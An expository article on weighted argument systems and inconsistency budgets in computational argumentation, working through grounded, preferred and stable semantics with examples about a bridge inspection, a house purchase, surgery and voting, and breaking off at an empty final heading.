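# Weighted argument systems and inconsistency budgets for tolerating weak attacks

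## How one unanswered objection defeats a claim

A weighted argument system is a formal model of disagreement in which every attack of one argument on another has a number for its strength. Dunne, Hunter and colleagues (2010), in *Weighted argument systems*, added an inconsistency budget, which caps the total strength of the attacks that a reasoner may disregard. The model belongs to computational argumentation, a subfield of artificial intelligence that studies how to draw conclusions from conflicting arguments. It extends a theory without numerical strengths that Dung (1995) proposed in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. Prakken (2025), in *Computational Argumentation*, a course reader from Utrecht University, still described Dung's theory as the generally accepted formal foundation of the field.

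The theory is meant to model how a conclusion can lose its standing and regain it without anyone withdrawing anything. Prakken's opening example is a dispute about a politician's health. One person argues that newspapers may not publish private medical information against the politician's will. The other accepts every premise of that argument but replies that the politician is a cabinet minister whose work the disease might affect, and that newspapers may publish whatever has public significance. The first conclusion is now no longer warranted. Then the first person answers that the disease is unlikely to affect the minister's work and that privacy takes priority in such a case, so the conclusion is warranted again. Classical deductive logic cannot model this, because whatever follows from a set of premises still follows after someone adds more.

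Dung took the principle behind such exchanges from an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best", and set out to state it precisely.

### Arguments, attacks and defence

An argument system is a pair (X, A), where X is a set of arguments, which we can take to be finite, and A is a set of ordered pairs of those arguments. (Dung calls this pair an "argumentation framework".) If (a, b) is in A, then a attacks b, which means that whoever accepts a has reason not to accept b. Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin stress in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics* that the system leaves out an argument's origin, its inner structure and every other feature that might set it apart, and keeps only the attacks.

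Three definitions do most of the work. Let S be a set of arguments.

- S is conflict-free if no member of S attacks a member of S. This rules out arguments that attack themselves.
- S defends an argument a if, for every argument b that attacks a, some member of S attacks b.
- S is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.

An admissible set is a position that someone could defend against every attack in the system. The empty set is always admissible because it has no members to defend, so admissibility alone does not determine what a reasoner should accept. Dung therefore defined several kinds of extension, which are sets of arguments that a reasoner may reasonably accept together. A rule for picking out extensions is called a semantics.

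The grounded extension is the most cautious extension. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. F(∅) contains exactly the arguments that nothing attacks, since the empty set can defend only those. Applying F again adds the arguments that these defend, and repeating this until nothing changes gives the grounded extension. It is the least fixed point of F, and every argument system has exactly one.

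A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. Every system has at least one, though it may be empty, and some systems have several. A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. Dung proved that every stable extension is also preferred, and that every preferred extension includes the grounded one. Some systems have no stable extension. If three arguments attack one another in a circle, each attacks the only argument that could defend it. The only admissible set is then the empty one, which attacks nothing, so it is not stable.

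When a system has more than one extension, the reasoner needs a rule for deciding whether to accept a single argument. Under a given semantics, an argument is credulously accepted if it is in at least one extension and sceptically accepted if it is in every extension. The two are equivalent under the grounded semantics, which gives only one extension. Dvořák and Dunne point out in *Computational Problems in Formal Argumentation and their Complexity* that if no stable extension exists, every argument is, oddly, sceptically accepted under the stable semantics, because no extension lacks it.

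Sceptical acceptance under the preferred semantics is weaker than membership of the grounded extension. Baroni and colleagues give an example with four arguments, in which a and b attack each other, both attack c, and c attacks d. The preferred extensions are {a, d} and {b, d}, so d is sceptically accepted. But every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty.

The semantics also differ greatly in how much computation they require. A computer can find the grounded extension in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the system. Deciding credulous acceptance under the preferred semantics is NP-complete, and nobody knows a fast general method for problems of that kind. Dvořák and Dunne place sceptical acceptance under the same semantics one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy.

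### The grounded algorithm on a claim, an objection and a reply

Take an invented exchange about a bridge.

- C, the claim: lorries may use the bridge, because last month's inspection found no faults.
- O, the objection: the inspection report has the wrong date on its cover, so nobody should rely on it.
- R, the reply: the inspector's signed log has the right date, and its findings match the report.

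R attacks O, and O attacks C. There are no other attacks. Dunne and colleagues compute the grounded extension with a short loop, which starts with two empty lists, "in" and "out":

1. Find the arguments that no remaining argument attacks. If there are none, stop and return the "in" list.
2. Put those arguments on the "in" list.
3. Put every argument that they attack on the "out" list.
4. Delete from the system all the arguments now on either list, together with their attacks, and go back to step 1.

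In the first round, R goes in because it is the only argument with no attackers, and O goes out because R attacks it. In the second round, only C is left. Its sole attacker, O, has been deleted, so C goes in. No arguments remain for a third round, so the grounded extension is {R, C}. The function F gives the same answer: F(∅) = {R}, F({R}) = {R, C}, and F({R, C}) = {R, C}. This set is also the only preferred extension and the only stable one.

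Now suppose the objector adds a fourth argument, D, that the signed log is a photocopy and someone could have altered it. D attacks R. The loop puts D in and R out, then O in and C out, so the claim falls. D defeats the claim even though it isn't about the bridge and doesn't attack the claim directly. Dung calls the last argument in an exchange of this form an indirect attack on the first. In a single chain like this one, the claim survives if the number of arguments, including the claim, is odd, and falls if it is even.

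### A slight objection counts in full

Without R and D, only the claim (C) and the objection about the date (O) remain. The loop puts O in and C out, then stops. The finding that the bridge is sound is therefore rejected because of an error on the report's cover.

Changing the semantics does not help. Nothing attacks O, so no set of arguments can defend C against it, and C is in no admissible set. The grounded and preferred extensions are admissible, so they exclude C. A stable extension attacks every argument outside itself, so it must contain O and therefore cannot contain C. Dung proved more generally that a system with no infinite chain of attacks, which for a finite system means no cycles, has exactly one extension, which is grounded, preferred and stable. C is rejected however good the inspection was, although a separate argument for the same conclusion, such as one based on a load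 test, could still be accepted.

Amgoud and Ben-Naim, in *Ranking-based Semantics for Argumentation Frameworks*, call this feature of Dung's theory "killing": if the attacker is in an extension, the target is out of it. In their counterexample, one doctor says that a patient should have surgery because the patient has cancer, and another replies that, statistically, surgery is unlikely to improve the patient's condition. The second argument weakens the first without destroying it, and the doctors might still reasonably operate, since a small chance is better than none. Dung's theory can't represent this weakening, and it also ignores the number of successful objections. Amgoud and Ben-Naim imagine a car buyer who hears that a make's engines fail early, then that its airbags are unreliable, and then that its spare parts are expensive. The buyer's confidence should drop each time, but in Dung's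 theory the first successful objection has the full effect and later ones add nothing.

The same authors grant that a single attack should sometimes defeat a claim outright. If the arguments are logical formulas and the attacks are contradictions between them, one contradiction is enough, and the attacks have no differences in strength to grade. The complaint concerns decisions and everyday evidence, where some objections are much weaker than others.

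A defender of the theory might also blame whoever drew the system. In Baroni and colleagues' account, someone first constructs the arguments and the attacks, and a semantics then evaluates them. That person could leave out the attack from O to C because a wrong date does not bear on the findings, or could add that point as a new argument against O. Both remedies work for a single slip. But the first hides the important judgement, because it treats the objection as worth nothing and leaves no record that anyone decided so. The second makes the outcome depend on who argues last, so the objector can reopen the dispute with one more quibble. Neither remedy seems adequate when there are many small objections. Someone who drops twenty of them one at a time, because each is slight, has never considered their combined weight.

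### Two arguments that attack each other

The other failure gives no verdict where the first gave a harsh one. Dunne and colleagues illustrate it with the purchase of a house:

- α₁: the house is in a good location, large enough for the family and affordable, so we should buy it.
- α₂: the house suffers from subsidence, which would be prohibitively expensive to fix, so we should not buy it.

Each argument attacks the other. The loop finds no argument without attackers, so it stops at once and returns an empty list, which means the grounded extension is empty. The preferred extensions are {α₁} and {α₂}, and both are stable. Each argument is therefore credulously accepted, but neither is sceptically accepted. A family that consulted the theory would learn that it could defend either buying or not buying.

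An empty grounded extension is sometimes the right result. Dung illustrates mutual attack with the Nixon diamond, a standard example in the field: Nixon was a Republican and therefore not a pacifist, but he was also a Quaker and therefore a pacifist. Someone who knows only those two facts has no ground for choosing between the conclusions. Sometimes a further argument breaks the deadlock. In another of Dung's examples, speakers from two countries at war blame each other's governments for blocking negotiations, each arguing that the other's government refuses to recognize their own. Neither can win until one adds that the other's government is a terrorist government, which would justify the refusal. Nothing attacks this third argument, so the loop puts it in, puts the opponent's argument out, and restores the speaker's first argument.

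In the house example, by contrast, the family needs no third argument, because it already knows that ruinous repairs count far more against a good location than the reverse. Dunne and colleagues say that both arguments are strong in their own right, but one attack is much weaker than the other. An argument system records that both attacks exist, but not this difference in their strength.

If the family ignored the weaker attack, that of α₁ on α₂, nothing would attack α₂, and the grounded extension would become {α₂}, the argument against buying. In the bridge example, ignoring the attack of O on C makes the grounded extension {O, C}. The reasoner then accepts that the report has the wrong date but still accepts its findings, which is probably what a sensible engineer would do. But ignoring attacks is easy to abuse. A family that loves the location could instead ignore the attack of α₂ on α₁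 and obtain {α₁}, and a careless engineer could dismiss an objection about cracks in the same way as one about dates.

Deciding when a reasoner may ignore an attack also requires deciding who measures its strength, which is just as hard. Bench-Capon's *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* distinguishes an attack from a defeat, which is an attack that succeeds with a particular audience. Two people may agree that higher taxes would promote equality and that lower taxes would promote enterprise, yet disagree about which argument defeats the other because they rank equality and enterprise differently. For attacks that don't involve values, Bench-Capon keeps Dung's rule that an attack succeeds whenever the reasoner accepts the attacking argument. The objection about the date doesn't involve values, so appealing to them would not save the claim about the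 bridge. Someone has to supply another measure to show that the objection is slight. That could be a family considering a house, a court, or the human or model that judges a debate between AI systems arguing opposing sides.

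## Weights on attacks and the inconsistency budget

The engineer who trusts the inspection despite the wrong date on its cover disregards one attack and keeps the rest. To say when that is reasonable, we need a measure of how strong each attack is and a limit on the total strength of the attacks that may be disregarded. *Inconsistency Tolerance in Weighted Argument Systems* (Dunne, Hunter and colleagues, 2009) gave the first version of both. The definitions below follow the group's fuller 2010 paper.

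### From weights to β-extensions

A weighted argument system is a triple (X, A, w), where X is the set of arguments and A is the set of attacks, as before. The function w assigns each attack a real number greater than 0, called its weight. Dunne and colleagues interpret the weight either as the strength of the attack or as our reluctance to disregard it, and treat the two readings as equivalent. Each attack has its own weight, so one argument can attack two others with different weights. The definitions don't specify where the weights come from.

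The weight of a set of attacks R is the sum of the weights of its members:

wt(R, w) = Σ w(a, b), summed over every attack (a, b) in R.

An inconsistency budget β is a real number, zero or greater. It fixes a family of discardable sets, which are the sets of attacks whose total weight does not exceed it:

sub(A, w, β) = {R ⊆ A : wt(R, w) ≤ β}.

For any semantics σ, a set of arguments S is a β-σ extension if there is some R in sub(A, w, β) such that S is a σ extension of (X, A \ R), the unweighted system left after deleting the attacks in R. Grounded and preferred semantics, for example, give β-grounded and β-preferred extensions. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) uses the same scheme with a number in place of β, as in "3-stable" or "5-grounded".

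For a small system we could find all the β-grounded extensions by hand:

1. List every set of attacks with a total weight of at most β. The empty set is always on the list.
2. For each set on the list, delete its attacks from the system and forget the weights of those that remain.
3. Run the grounded loop on what is left.
4. Collect the results, counting duplicates once.

The weights matter only in the first step, where they determine which attacks may be discarded. An attack that stays has exactly the effect it has in Dung's theory. Attacks cannot be partly discarded, so a budget of 5 does not reduce an attack of weight 9 to one of weight 4. If the source of that attack is accepted, the target is still rejected. The "killing" that Amgoud and Ben-Naim object to is therefore still present in every system that step 2 produces.

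Summing the weights does address one of the earlier complaints. Suppose that twenty separate, unanswered objections to the bridge each have weight 1, and that β is 5. The engineer can discard at most five, so at least fifteen remain and the claim is in no β-grounded extension. If the budget limited only the weight of the heaviest discarded attack, the engineer could discard all twenty.

### Zero weights and a zero budget

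Dunne and colleagues exclude weights of zero, though they grant that such weights might be interesting in some cases. They argue that if you appealed to a zero-weight attack to support an argument, an opponent could discard it without using any of the inconsistency budget, so it hardly seems to be an attack.

Excluding zero weights also keeps Dung's unweighted theory as a special case of the weighted one. If every weight is positive, the only set of attacks with a total weight of 0 is the empty set, so sub(A, w, 0) = {∅}. At β = 0 the reasoner can discard nothing, and the β-extensions are exactly Dung's extensions under any semantics. A single zero-weight attack could break this equivalence. If the bridge example contains only the claim C and the objection O about the date, and O's attack on C has weight 0, then sub(A, w, 0) has two members, one of which contains the attack, and there are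 two 0-grounded extensions, {O} and {O, C}. In *Weighted Attacks in Argumentation Frameworks*, Coste-Marquis, Konieczny and colleagues (2012) instead avoid the problem by restricting weights to whole numbers and letting a zero between two arguments mean that there is no attack.

Weights therefore have no effect when the inconsistency budget β is 0. An unanswered attack of weight 0.001 then defeats its target, just as one of weight 1,000 does.

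### Why one budget gives several grounded extensions

Unlike an unweighted system, a weighted system with a positive budget can have many grounded extensions, because removing each discardable set of attacks leaves a different unweighted system with its own grounded extension.

A small example from Dunne and colleagues has three arguments, x, y and z. Argument y attacks x and z with weight 2 each, and x and z each attack y with weight 1. With β = 2, there are three β-grounded extensions. Discarding nothing gives the empty set, since every argument has an attacker. Discarding both attacks on y uses the full budget (1 + 1) and gives {y}. Discarding y's attack on x also uses the full budget and leaves x without attackers, so x is in, y is out and z is in, which gives {x, z}. Discarding y's attack on z instead gives the same set. The definition of a β-grounded extension does not rank the three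 sets.

Their larger example has eight arguments, which we can call a₁ to a₈. Argument a₄ attacks a₅ with weight 1, and a₅ attacks a₄ with weight 2. The other six attacks all have weight 5: a₄ attacks a₃, which attacks a₁ and a₂; a₅ attacks a₆, which attacks a₇ and a₈. Dunne and colleagues tabulate the extensions for four budgets. We have added the second column here, which shows the set of attacks that each budget newly allows us to discard.

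| β | New discardable set | β-grounded extensions | β-preferred extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the empty set | ∅ | {a₁, a₂, a₄, a₆}, {a₃, a₅, a₇, a₈} |
| 1 | a₄'s attack on a₅ | ∅, {a₃, a₅, a₇, a₈} | the same two |
| 2 | a₅'s attack on a₄ | ∅, {a₃, a₅, a₇, a₈}, {a₁, a₂, a₄, a₆} | the same two |
| 3 | both of those attacks | ∅, {a₃, a₅, a₇, a₈}, {a₁, a₂, a₄, a₆}, {a₁, a₂, a₄, a₅, a₇, a₈} | the same two and {a₁, a₂, a₄, a₅, a₇, a₈} |

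In the first row the budget is zero. Every argument has an attacker, so the grounded loop stops immediately and returns the empty set. The two preferred extensions correspond to the two ways of resolving the conflict between a₄ and a₅.

A budget of 1 is enough to discard the attack of a₄ on a₅, the lighter of the two attacks between them. Nothing now attacks a₅, so the loop puts it in and puts a₄ and a₆ out. That leaves a₃, a₇ and a₈ without attackers, so they go in, and a₁ and a₂ go out because a₃ attacks them. The empty set stays in the row because the reasoner may still discard nothing.

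At β = 2 the reasoner may instead discard the attack of a₅ on a₄. Then a₄ is in, a₅ and a₃ are out, and a₁, a₂ and a₆ are in as a result. The reasoner cannot yet discard both attacks, because their weights sum to 3. Each of the eight arguments is now in at least one β-grounded extension, but no extension contains both a₄ and a₅.

At β = 3 we can discard both attacks. Then a₄ and a₅ enter the set, a₃ and a₆ leave it, and the remaining four arguments have no attackers left. The resulting set contains two arguments that attack each other in the original system. Like β-extensions in general, it is conflict-free only relative to the attacks we keep. We want this for the bridge, so that the engineer can accept both O and C. It is less attractive for the house with subsidence, where a large enough budget would let the family accept both the argument for buying and the argument against.

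The preferred column changes less because the preferred semantics already allowed each side of the conflict with a budget of 0. The only new extension combines both sides, and it requires a budget of 3.

The number of arguments that appear in at least one β-grounded extension goes from none to four, then to eight, and then stays at eight. Budgets between those in the rows add nothing, so a budget of 0.99 has the same effect as a budget of 0. Dunne and colleagues suggest looking experimentally for such "discontinuities", points where a slightly larger budget brings in many more arguments. Here a single unit of budget brings in four arguments at a time, because a₄ and a₅ each determine the status of the arguments in a whole branch.

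### Raising the budget rescues claims on one reading and tests them on the other

When there are several β-grounded extensions, the distinction between credulous and sceptical acceptance, which made no difference for the grounded semantics, becomes important. In *ConArg*, a paper on a software tool for solving argument systems, Bistarelli and Santini (2012) apply the distinction to these extensions in the same way as to preferred ones.

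Raising the budget has opposite effects on the two, and the proof is short. Let β′ be larger than β.

1. A set of attacks with a total weight of at most β also has a total weight of at most β′. Every set that was discardable is still discardable.
2. Every β-σ extension is therefore also a β′-σ extension. The larger budget may add extensions but cannot take any away.
3. An argument that was in at least one extension is still in that one, so credulous acceptance can only spread.
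4. An argument that was in every extension must now be in any new ones too, so sceptical acceptance can only shrink.

This applies to the whole collection of extensions. A reasoner who discards more attacks does not necessarily end up with a larger set of accepted arguments. Deleting an attack helps its target, but the target may then defeat another argument, as the example of the discarded reply below shows.

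Any budget allows discarding no attacks, so Dung's grounded extension is always one of the β-grounded extensions. An argument outside Dung's grounded extension is therefore not sceptically accepted under any budget, and an argument inside it is always credulously accepted. The two kinds of acceptance coincide at β = 0. As β increases, more arguments may become credulously accepted and fewer may remain sceptically accepted.

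Once β reaches the total weight of all the attacks in the system, the reasoner may discard every attack, so every argument is credulously accepted. The reasoner may also keep any single attack and discard the rest, so any argument that has an attacker is missing from some β-grounded extension. Only the arguments that had no attackers to begin with are still sceptically accepted. Coste-Marquis and colleagues write that a sufficiently large budget leaves the full set of arguments as the only extension, but by their own definition it is only one among others, because the reasoner may always discard fewer attacks.

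Under credulous acceptance, a budget can rescue a claim that is under attack, and a large enough budget will rescue any claim. Dunne and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that for every set of arguments there is a budget large enough for the reasoner to discard every attack on its members. Under sceptical acceptance, a budget can't rescue a claim. A claim that already stands must still stand no matter which attacks the reasoner disregards, as long as their total weight is at most β. The word "tolerance" is therefore a little misleading, since a sceptical reasoner who tolerates more inconsistency draws fewer conclusions.

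Both effects are visible in a three-argument cycle that Baldi and colleagues use. Argument a attacks b with weight 2, b attacks c with weight 1, and c attacks a with weight 4. They use the stable semantics, under which the cycle has no extension at β = 0. All three arguments are then sceptically accepted in the empty sense noted earlier, and none is credulously accepted. At β = 1 the reasoner may discard b's attack on c, which gives {b, c}, so b and c are accepted on both readings. At β = 2 discarding a's attack on b becomes possible and adds {a, b}. All three arguments are now credulously accepted, but only b is in both extensions. At β = 4 the third attack can go, which adds {a, c}, and no argument is in every extension any longer. (Baldi and colleagues obtain {a, b} at β = 3 by discarding both of the lighter attacks. Discarding both in fact gives {b, c}, and {a, b} needs only the attack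 of a on b to go.)

### A slight objection and a slight reply

In the bridge example, the objection O about the date attacks the claim C. Suppose this attack has weight 1 and nobody replies to O. For any budget below 1, the only β-grounded extension is {O}, so C is not accepted. At β = 1 the reasoner may discard the attack, so the extensions are {O} and {O, C}, and C is credulously accepted. C is not sceptically accepted at any budget, because {O} is always an extension. O is in both extensions because it has no attackers, and deleting attacks cannot give it any.

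Now take a graver objection with a feeble answer.

- K, the objection: a photograph taken since the inspection shows a crack in a main girder.
- P, the reply: the photograph is blurred, so the line in it might be a shadow.

The objection K attacks the claim C with weight 9, and the reply P attacks K with weight 1. At β = 0 the loop puts P in, K out and C in, so the lorries may cross. At β = 1 the reasoner may discard P's attack on K. Nothing then attacks K, so K is in and C is out. The β-grounded extensions at β = 1 are therefore {P, C} and {P, K}. C goes from sceptical to merely credulous acceptance because the budget lets the reasoner discard the weak attack that defended it.

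The claim C loses its sceptical standing as soon as the budget covers the reply P's attack on the objection K, whether K's attack on C has weight 9 or 90. A reasoner with a budget of 9 could discard K's attack on C, but that would only give {P, C} again.

For comparison, we restore the original reply R, that the inspector's signed log has the right date, and give its attack on O a weight of 9. At β = 1 the reasoner may discard O's attack on C, but this changes nothing because C was already in. The reasoner cannot discard R's attack until β reaches 9. The claim's standing in the three cases is as follows.

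| Case | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight objection O (1), no reply | C rejected | C credulous only | C credulous only |
| Slight objection O (1), strong reply R (9) | C accepted | C sceptical and credulous | C credulous only |
| Grave objection K (9), slight reply P (1) | C accepted | C credulous only | C credulous only |

At β = 1 the first and third cases have the same result, though most people would judge them differently. In the first case the good claim faces only a trivial objection, whereas in the third it faces a serious objection that is itself countered only by a trivial one. A sensible engineer would presumably accept the claim in the first two cases and withhold it in the third.

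No budget gives those three verdicts under either reading. In the third case, C is already credulously accepted at β = 0, and raising the budget never removes a credulously accepted argument. Sceptical acceptance fails on the first case, because C is not accepted at β = 0 and a larger budget never adds sceptically accepted arguments. The budget applies equally to every attack, so a reasoner who may discard a weak objection may also discard a weak reply. To treat the two differently, the reasoner would need a further rule about which attacks can be discarded, but the definition allows R to be any subset of A that the budget covers.

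The sceptical reading still gives the more useful answer in the third case, since it shows how weakly the claim is defended. The 2009 paper by Dunne and colleagues gives a medical example of this. The claim is that a patient needs bypass surgery now. One argument, that the patient will die in theatre, attacks this claim. Two arguments attack that objection: that the patient will die within a week without surgery, and that the patient will have impaired heart function. Each attack's weight is the penalty if the attacking argument is true, multiplied by the probability that it is true. The attack on surgery has a penalty of 100 and a probability of 0.5, so its weight is 50. The attacks on the objection have weights of 89.9 and 5.

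Surgery drops out of a β-grounded extension only if the objection is reinstated, which requires removing both attacks on it. Those attacks weigh 94.9 in total, so surgery is in every β-grounded extension for any budget below 94.9. In a second version of the case, the probability of dying in theatre rises to 0.9 and the probability of dying within a week without surgery falls to 0.1. The attack on surgery now weighs 90, and the two attacks on the objection weigh 10 and 5. Once β reaches 15, some β-grounded extension leaves surgery out. With a budget of 20, surgery is therefore sceptically accepted for the first patient but not for the second.

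Dunne and colleagues call both results reasonable, and they seem so if the question is how much risk the case for surgery can withstand. But the figures of 94.9 and 15 measure only the defence. If the second patient's chance of dying in theatre fell back to 0.5 and everything else stayed the same, the attack on surgery would weigh 50 instead of 90, but the threshold would still be 15. Under a credulous reading, the example shows no difference between the patients, because surgery is in Dung's grounded extension in both cases and so stays credulously accepted at every budget.

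### When sceptical acceptance is empty

The eight-argument table shows a weakness of the sceptical reading. The empty set is a β-grounded extension in every row, so no argument is sceptically accepted at any budget. Dunne and colleagues state as a proposition that, for any weighted argument system and any budget β, at least one argument belongs to every β-grounded extension if and only if the original system contains an unattacked argument.

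As with O above, an unattacked argument is in every extension, because deleting attacks cannot give it an attacker and so it always enters in the first round of the loop. If every argument has an attacker, no argument is in every extension, because discarding no attacks yields an empty grounded extension. Both results hold whatever the budget β. A system such as the house purchase, where the two arguments attack each other, therefore has no sceptical conclusion, even if one attack is a hundred times heavier than the other.

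Dunne and colleagues conclude that sceptical grounded acceptance is sometimes "of limited value". Coste-Marquis and colleagues try to repair it by ignoring the empty extension whenever a non-empty one exists, and accepting the arguments that are in all the remaining extensions. Their example is a cycle in which a attacks b with weight 3, b attacks c with weight 4 and c attacks a with weight 5. At β = 3 the β-grounded extensions are the empty set and {a, b}, so the ordinary sceptical rule accepts nothing, while the repaired rule accepts a and b. For the house purchase, the repaired rule would accept the argument against buying from when the budget covered the weaker attack until it covered the stronger one.

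The repaired rule also changes how acceptance depends on the budget. In the cycle, nothing is accepted below β = 3, where a and b become accepted. At β = 4, {b, c} also becomes an extension, so only b is still accepted. At β = 5, {a, c} becomes an extension too, and nothing is accepted. The set of conclusions grows only once, when the first non-empty extension appears, and can only shrink as the budget increases further.

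However, adding an unrelated argument can undo this repair. If we add to the cycle an argument d that attacks nothing and that nothing attacks, the β-grounded extensions at β = 3 become {d} and {a, b, d}. Neither is empty, so the rule ignores neither, and d is accepted but a and b no longer are. The repair also does not help with the claim about the bridge, because the extension that excludes C is {O}, which is not empty.

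## What a weight measures and how weights combine

An inconsistency budget applies to a sum of weights, each taken as given. Dunne and colleagues don't require the weights to have a particular meaning, and assume only that they are real numbers and "may be combined additively". This is a stronger assumption than it looks, because the sum of some numbers, such as house numbers, measures nothing. For a budget of 5 to make sense, five objections of weight 1 must together matter as much as one objection of weight 5.

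In the paper, a weight can represent the number of votes for an attack, the degree of logical contradiction between two arguments, or the rank of one kind of attack relative to others. All three readings assign the weight to the attack, whereas much of the earlier work assigned it to the argument, so this choice needs a separate defence.

### Why the weight goes on the attack

In the house example, we call the argument from location weaker only after comparing it with the argument from subsidence. Dunne and colleagues conclude that in cases like this, any strength we give the argument derives from the strength of the attack.

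Attack weights also carry more information than argument strengths. A system of n arguments has n argument strengths but up to n² attack weights, so the same argument can be a weak objection to one claim and a strong objection to another. For example, the wrong date on the inspection report hardly matters to the claim that the bridge is sound but matters a great deal to a claim that the inspectors met their deadline.

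We can also change the weight of one attack without reconsidering the others, but if we raise the strength of an argument, we have to check every conflict that involves it. If two arguments attack each other only slightly, a reasoner with weighted attacks can accept both, whereas a ranking of the arguments only determines which one to reject.

The same paper grants that the strength of an argument is sometimes the basic notion. The reliability of a witness seems to be an example, since it affects every attack the testimony makes. Several recent systems start from argument strength. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) presents a tool in which a language model produces evidence for and against a claim and rates its confidence in each argument. The attacks have no weights. *Eliciting Rational Initial Weights in Gradual Argumentation* (2025) also puts the initial weight on the argument, where it represents the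 argument's trustworthiness or the certainty of its premises. *Causal Discovery as Dialectical Aggregation* (2026), which uses argumentation to infer causes from data, gives separate strengths to arguments and attacks.

*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) found modest gains from scoring arguments separately from their attacks and supports. Its system predicts the outcomes of debates, Supreme Court cases and Wikipedia deletion discussions. A language model writes arguments from each speaker's point of view, then scores the validity of each argument and, separately, the validity of its attack on its target or support for it. The system answered 78.41% of 2,186 true-or-false questions correctly. With a single score covering both matters, accuracy fell to 76.72%, or about 37 fewer correct answers. The gap was a little wider, 74.75% against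 72.37%, when the system started without a prior estimate of the answer. The system multiplies each attacker's strength by the weight of its attack and never discards anything under a budget, so the result supports recording two numbers but provides little evidence about how to use them.

### Votes for an attack

When a group evaluates the arguments, the weight of an attack can be the number or share of members who endorse it. Dunne and colleagues illustrate this with the Condorcet paradox, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each option attacks the other two, and the weight of each attack is the share of voters who prefer the attacking option.

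Suppose 60% prefer A to B (x = 0.6), 70% prefer B to C (y = 0.7) and 65% prefer C to A (z = 0.65). Every option has attackers, so Dung's grounded extension is empty. To get a non-empty one, we must discard every attack on at least one option.

| Option | Attacks on it | Sum | Heaviest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 from B, 0.65 from C | 1.05 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.60 from A, 0.30 from C | 0.90 | 0.60 |
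| C | 0.70 from B, 0.35 from A | 1.05 | 0.70 |

Freeing B requires the smallest budget, x + (1 − y) = 0.9. At that budget, the β-grounded extensions are the empty set and {B}. At 1.05, {A} and {C} are also extensions, so {B} is the only nonempty extension only for budgets of at least 0.9 and below 1.05.

When x is the smallest majority, the paper instead gives the minimum budget as x + (1 − y) + (1 − z), which is 1.25 here, with B and C then both unattacked. This is wrong by the paper's own definition, because a budget of 1.25 covers removing A's attacks on B and C and C's attack on B, but not B's attack on C, which has weight 0.7. Freeing both would take a budget of 1.95. The smallest majority also doesn't always identify the option that needs the smallest budget. With x = 0.55, y = 0.56 and z = 0.9, freeing B takes 0.99 and freeing C only 0.66.

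Votes can reasonably be added, because each counts the same. With 100 voters, a total weight of 0.9 means setting aside 90 votes, which may come from fewer than 90 people, since one voter can be overruled on two comparisons. Picking the option that can be freed by setting aside the least weight is in effect Borda's rule from voting theory, which favours the option with the most votes in total across its pairwise comparisons.

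The totals are harder to compare when options have been compared with different numbers of rivals. Dunne and colleagues add a fourth option, D, which the voters have compared only with B and C. If 60% prefer C to D and 60% prefer D to B, freeing D requires a budget of 1.0 and freeing A still requires 1.05, but C now requires 1.45 and B requires 1.5. B previously required the smallest budget and now requires the largest. This is mostly because B lost to D, but even if 90% had preferred B to D, the extra comparison would have added 0.1 to B's total. Because the weights are summed, each comparison adds to an option's total unless every voter prefers that option.

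Votes also measure how many people endorse an attack, which may differ from how much the attack matters. If a committee votes on whether the wrong date counts against the inspection report at all, and everyone agrees that it does, the objection gets the greatest possible weight even if the error matters little.

### Degrees of contradiction

On the second reading, an attack is heavier the more its source contradicts the premises of its target. In an example from Dunne and colleagues, the premises of argument A₁ are that a, b and c are all true and that d follows from them. Argument A₂ concludes that a and b are true but c is false, and A₃ concludes that all three are false. Both A₂ and A₃ contradict the premises of A₁, so in this kind of logic they are "undercuts" of A₁.

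To measure the degree of an undercut, we find the smallest number of letters whose truth value we would have to change to get from a situation where the attacker's conclusion holds to one where the target's premises hold. We then divide by the number of letters in the language. A₂ needs one change and A₃ needs three, so the paper gives their degrees as 1/3 and 1. (Those figures leave out d. Counting it gives 1/4 and 3/4, in the same ratio.)

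Adding these degrees is correct only when the objections contradict A₁ on different letters. If one objector says that b is false and another says that c is false, each contradicts A₁ on one letter and together they contradict it on two, so the sum is correct. If both say that c is false, together they contradict A₁ on only one letter, but the sum counts it twice.

The degrees also need a common unit, which the paper's second example lacks. In it, someone argues that all n objects have some property. A reply that at least one object lacks the property gets a degree of 1/n, and a reply that none has it gets a degree of n. The first degree is a share of the objects and the second is a count. With 100 objects, the degrees are 0.01 and 100, a ratio of ten thousand to one, although the second reply disputes the claim for only a hundred times as many objects as the first. Using shares for both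 gives 0.01 and 1.

The measure treats all letters alike, which is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to find trivial objections. "The date on the cover is right" is one letter, and so is "the main girder has no crack", so an objection that denies either has the same degree. We could give the letters different importance, but then someone has to make the judgement that the measure was supposed to replace.

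### A ranking of kinds of attack

In the third reading, weights rank attacks by strength. In the paper's example, three arguments recommend different therapies for one patient, each based on a different set of symptoms. Two of the three symptoms behind argument B are strongly present, compared with one of three for A and one of two for C. Dunne and colleagues therefore have B attack A with weight 2 and C with weight 1.34, roughly the ratios of those fractions. Comparisons of cost or side effects could supply further attacks, with heavier weights for the criteria the decision-maker considers more important. According to the paper, only the relative sizes of the weights matter.

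If weights only rank attacks by strength, adding them is meaningless. Suppose we assign trivial, minor and serious attacks weights of 1, 2 and 3. Two minor attacks then outweigh a serious one. If we use 1, 2 and 10 instead, a serious attack outweighs four minor ones. A reasoner with a budget of 4 could discard the serious attack under the first set of weights but not under the second. Both sets give the same ranking, so the ranking can't determine which to use.

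Adding weights requires meaningful ratios as well as an order. The unit doesn't matter, because doubling every weight and the budget leaves the same sets of attacks within budget. The symptom weights are a kind of ratio, but adding them still gives odd results. An attack between two equally well-supported diagnoses would get a weight of 1, so discarding two such attacks would use as much of the budget as discarding one attack with a two-to-one advantage in support.

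In the bypass surgery example, each weight was a penalty multiplied by its probability. These expected penalties seem better suited to addition than weights under any of the three readings, because expected losses can be added even when the events behind them are connected, as long as no harm is counted twice.

### A maximum in place of the sum

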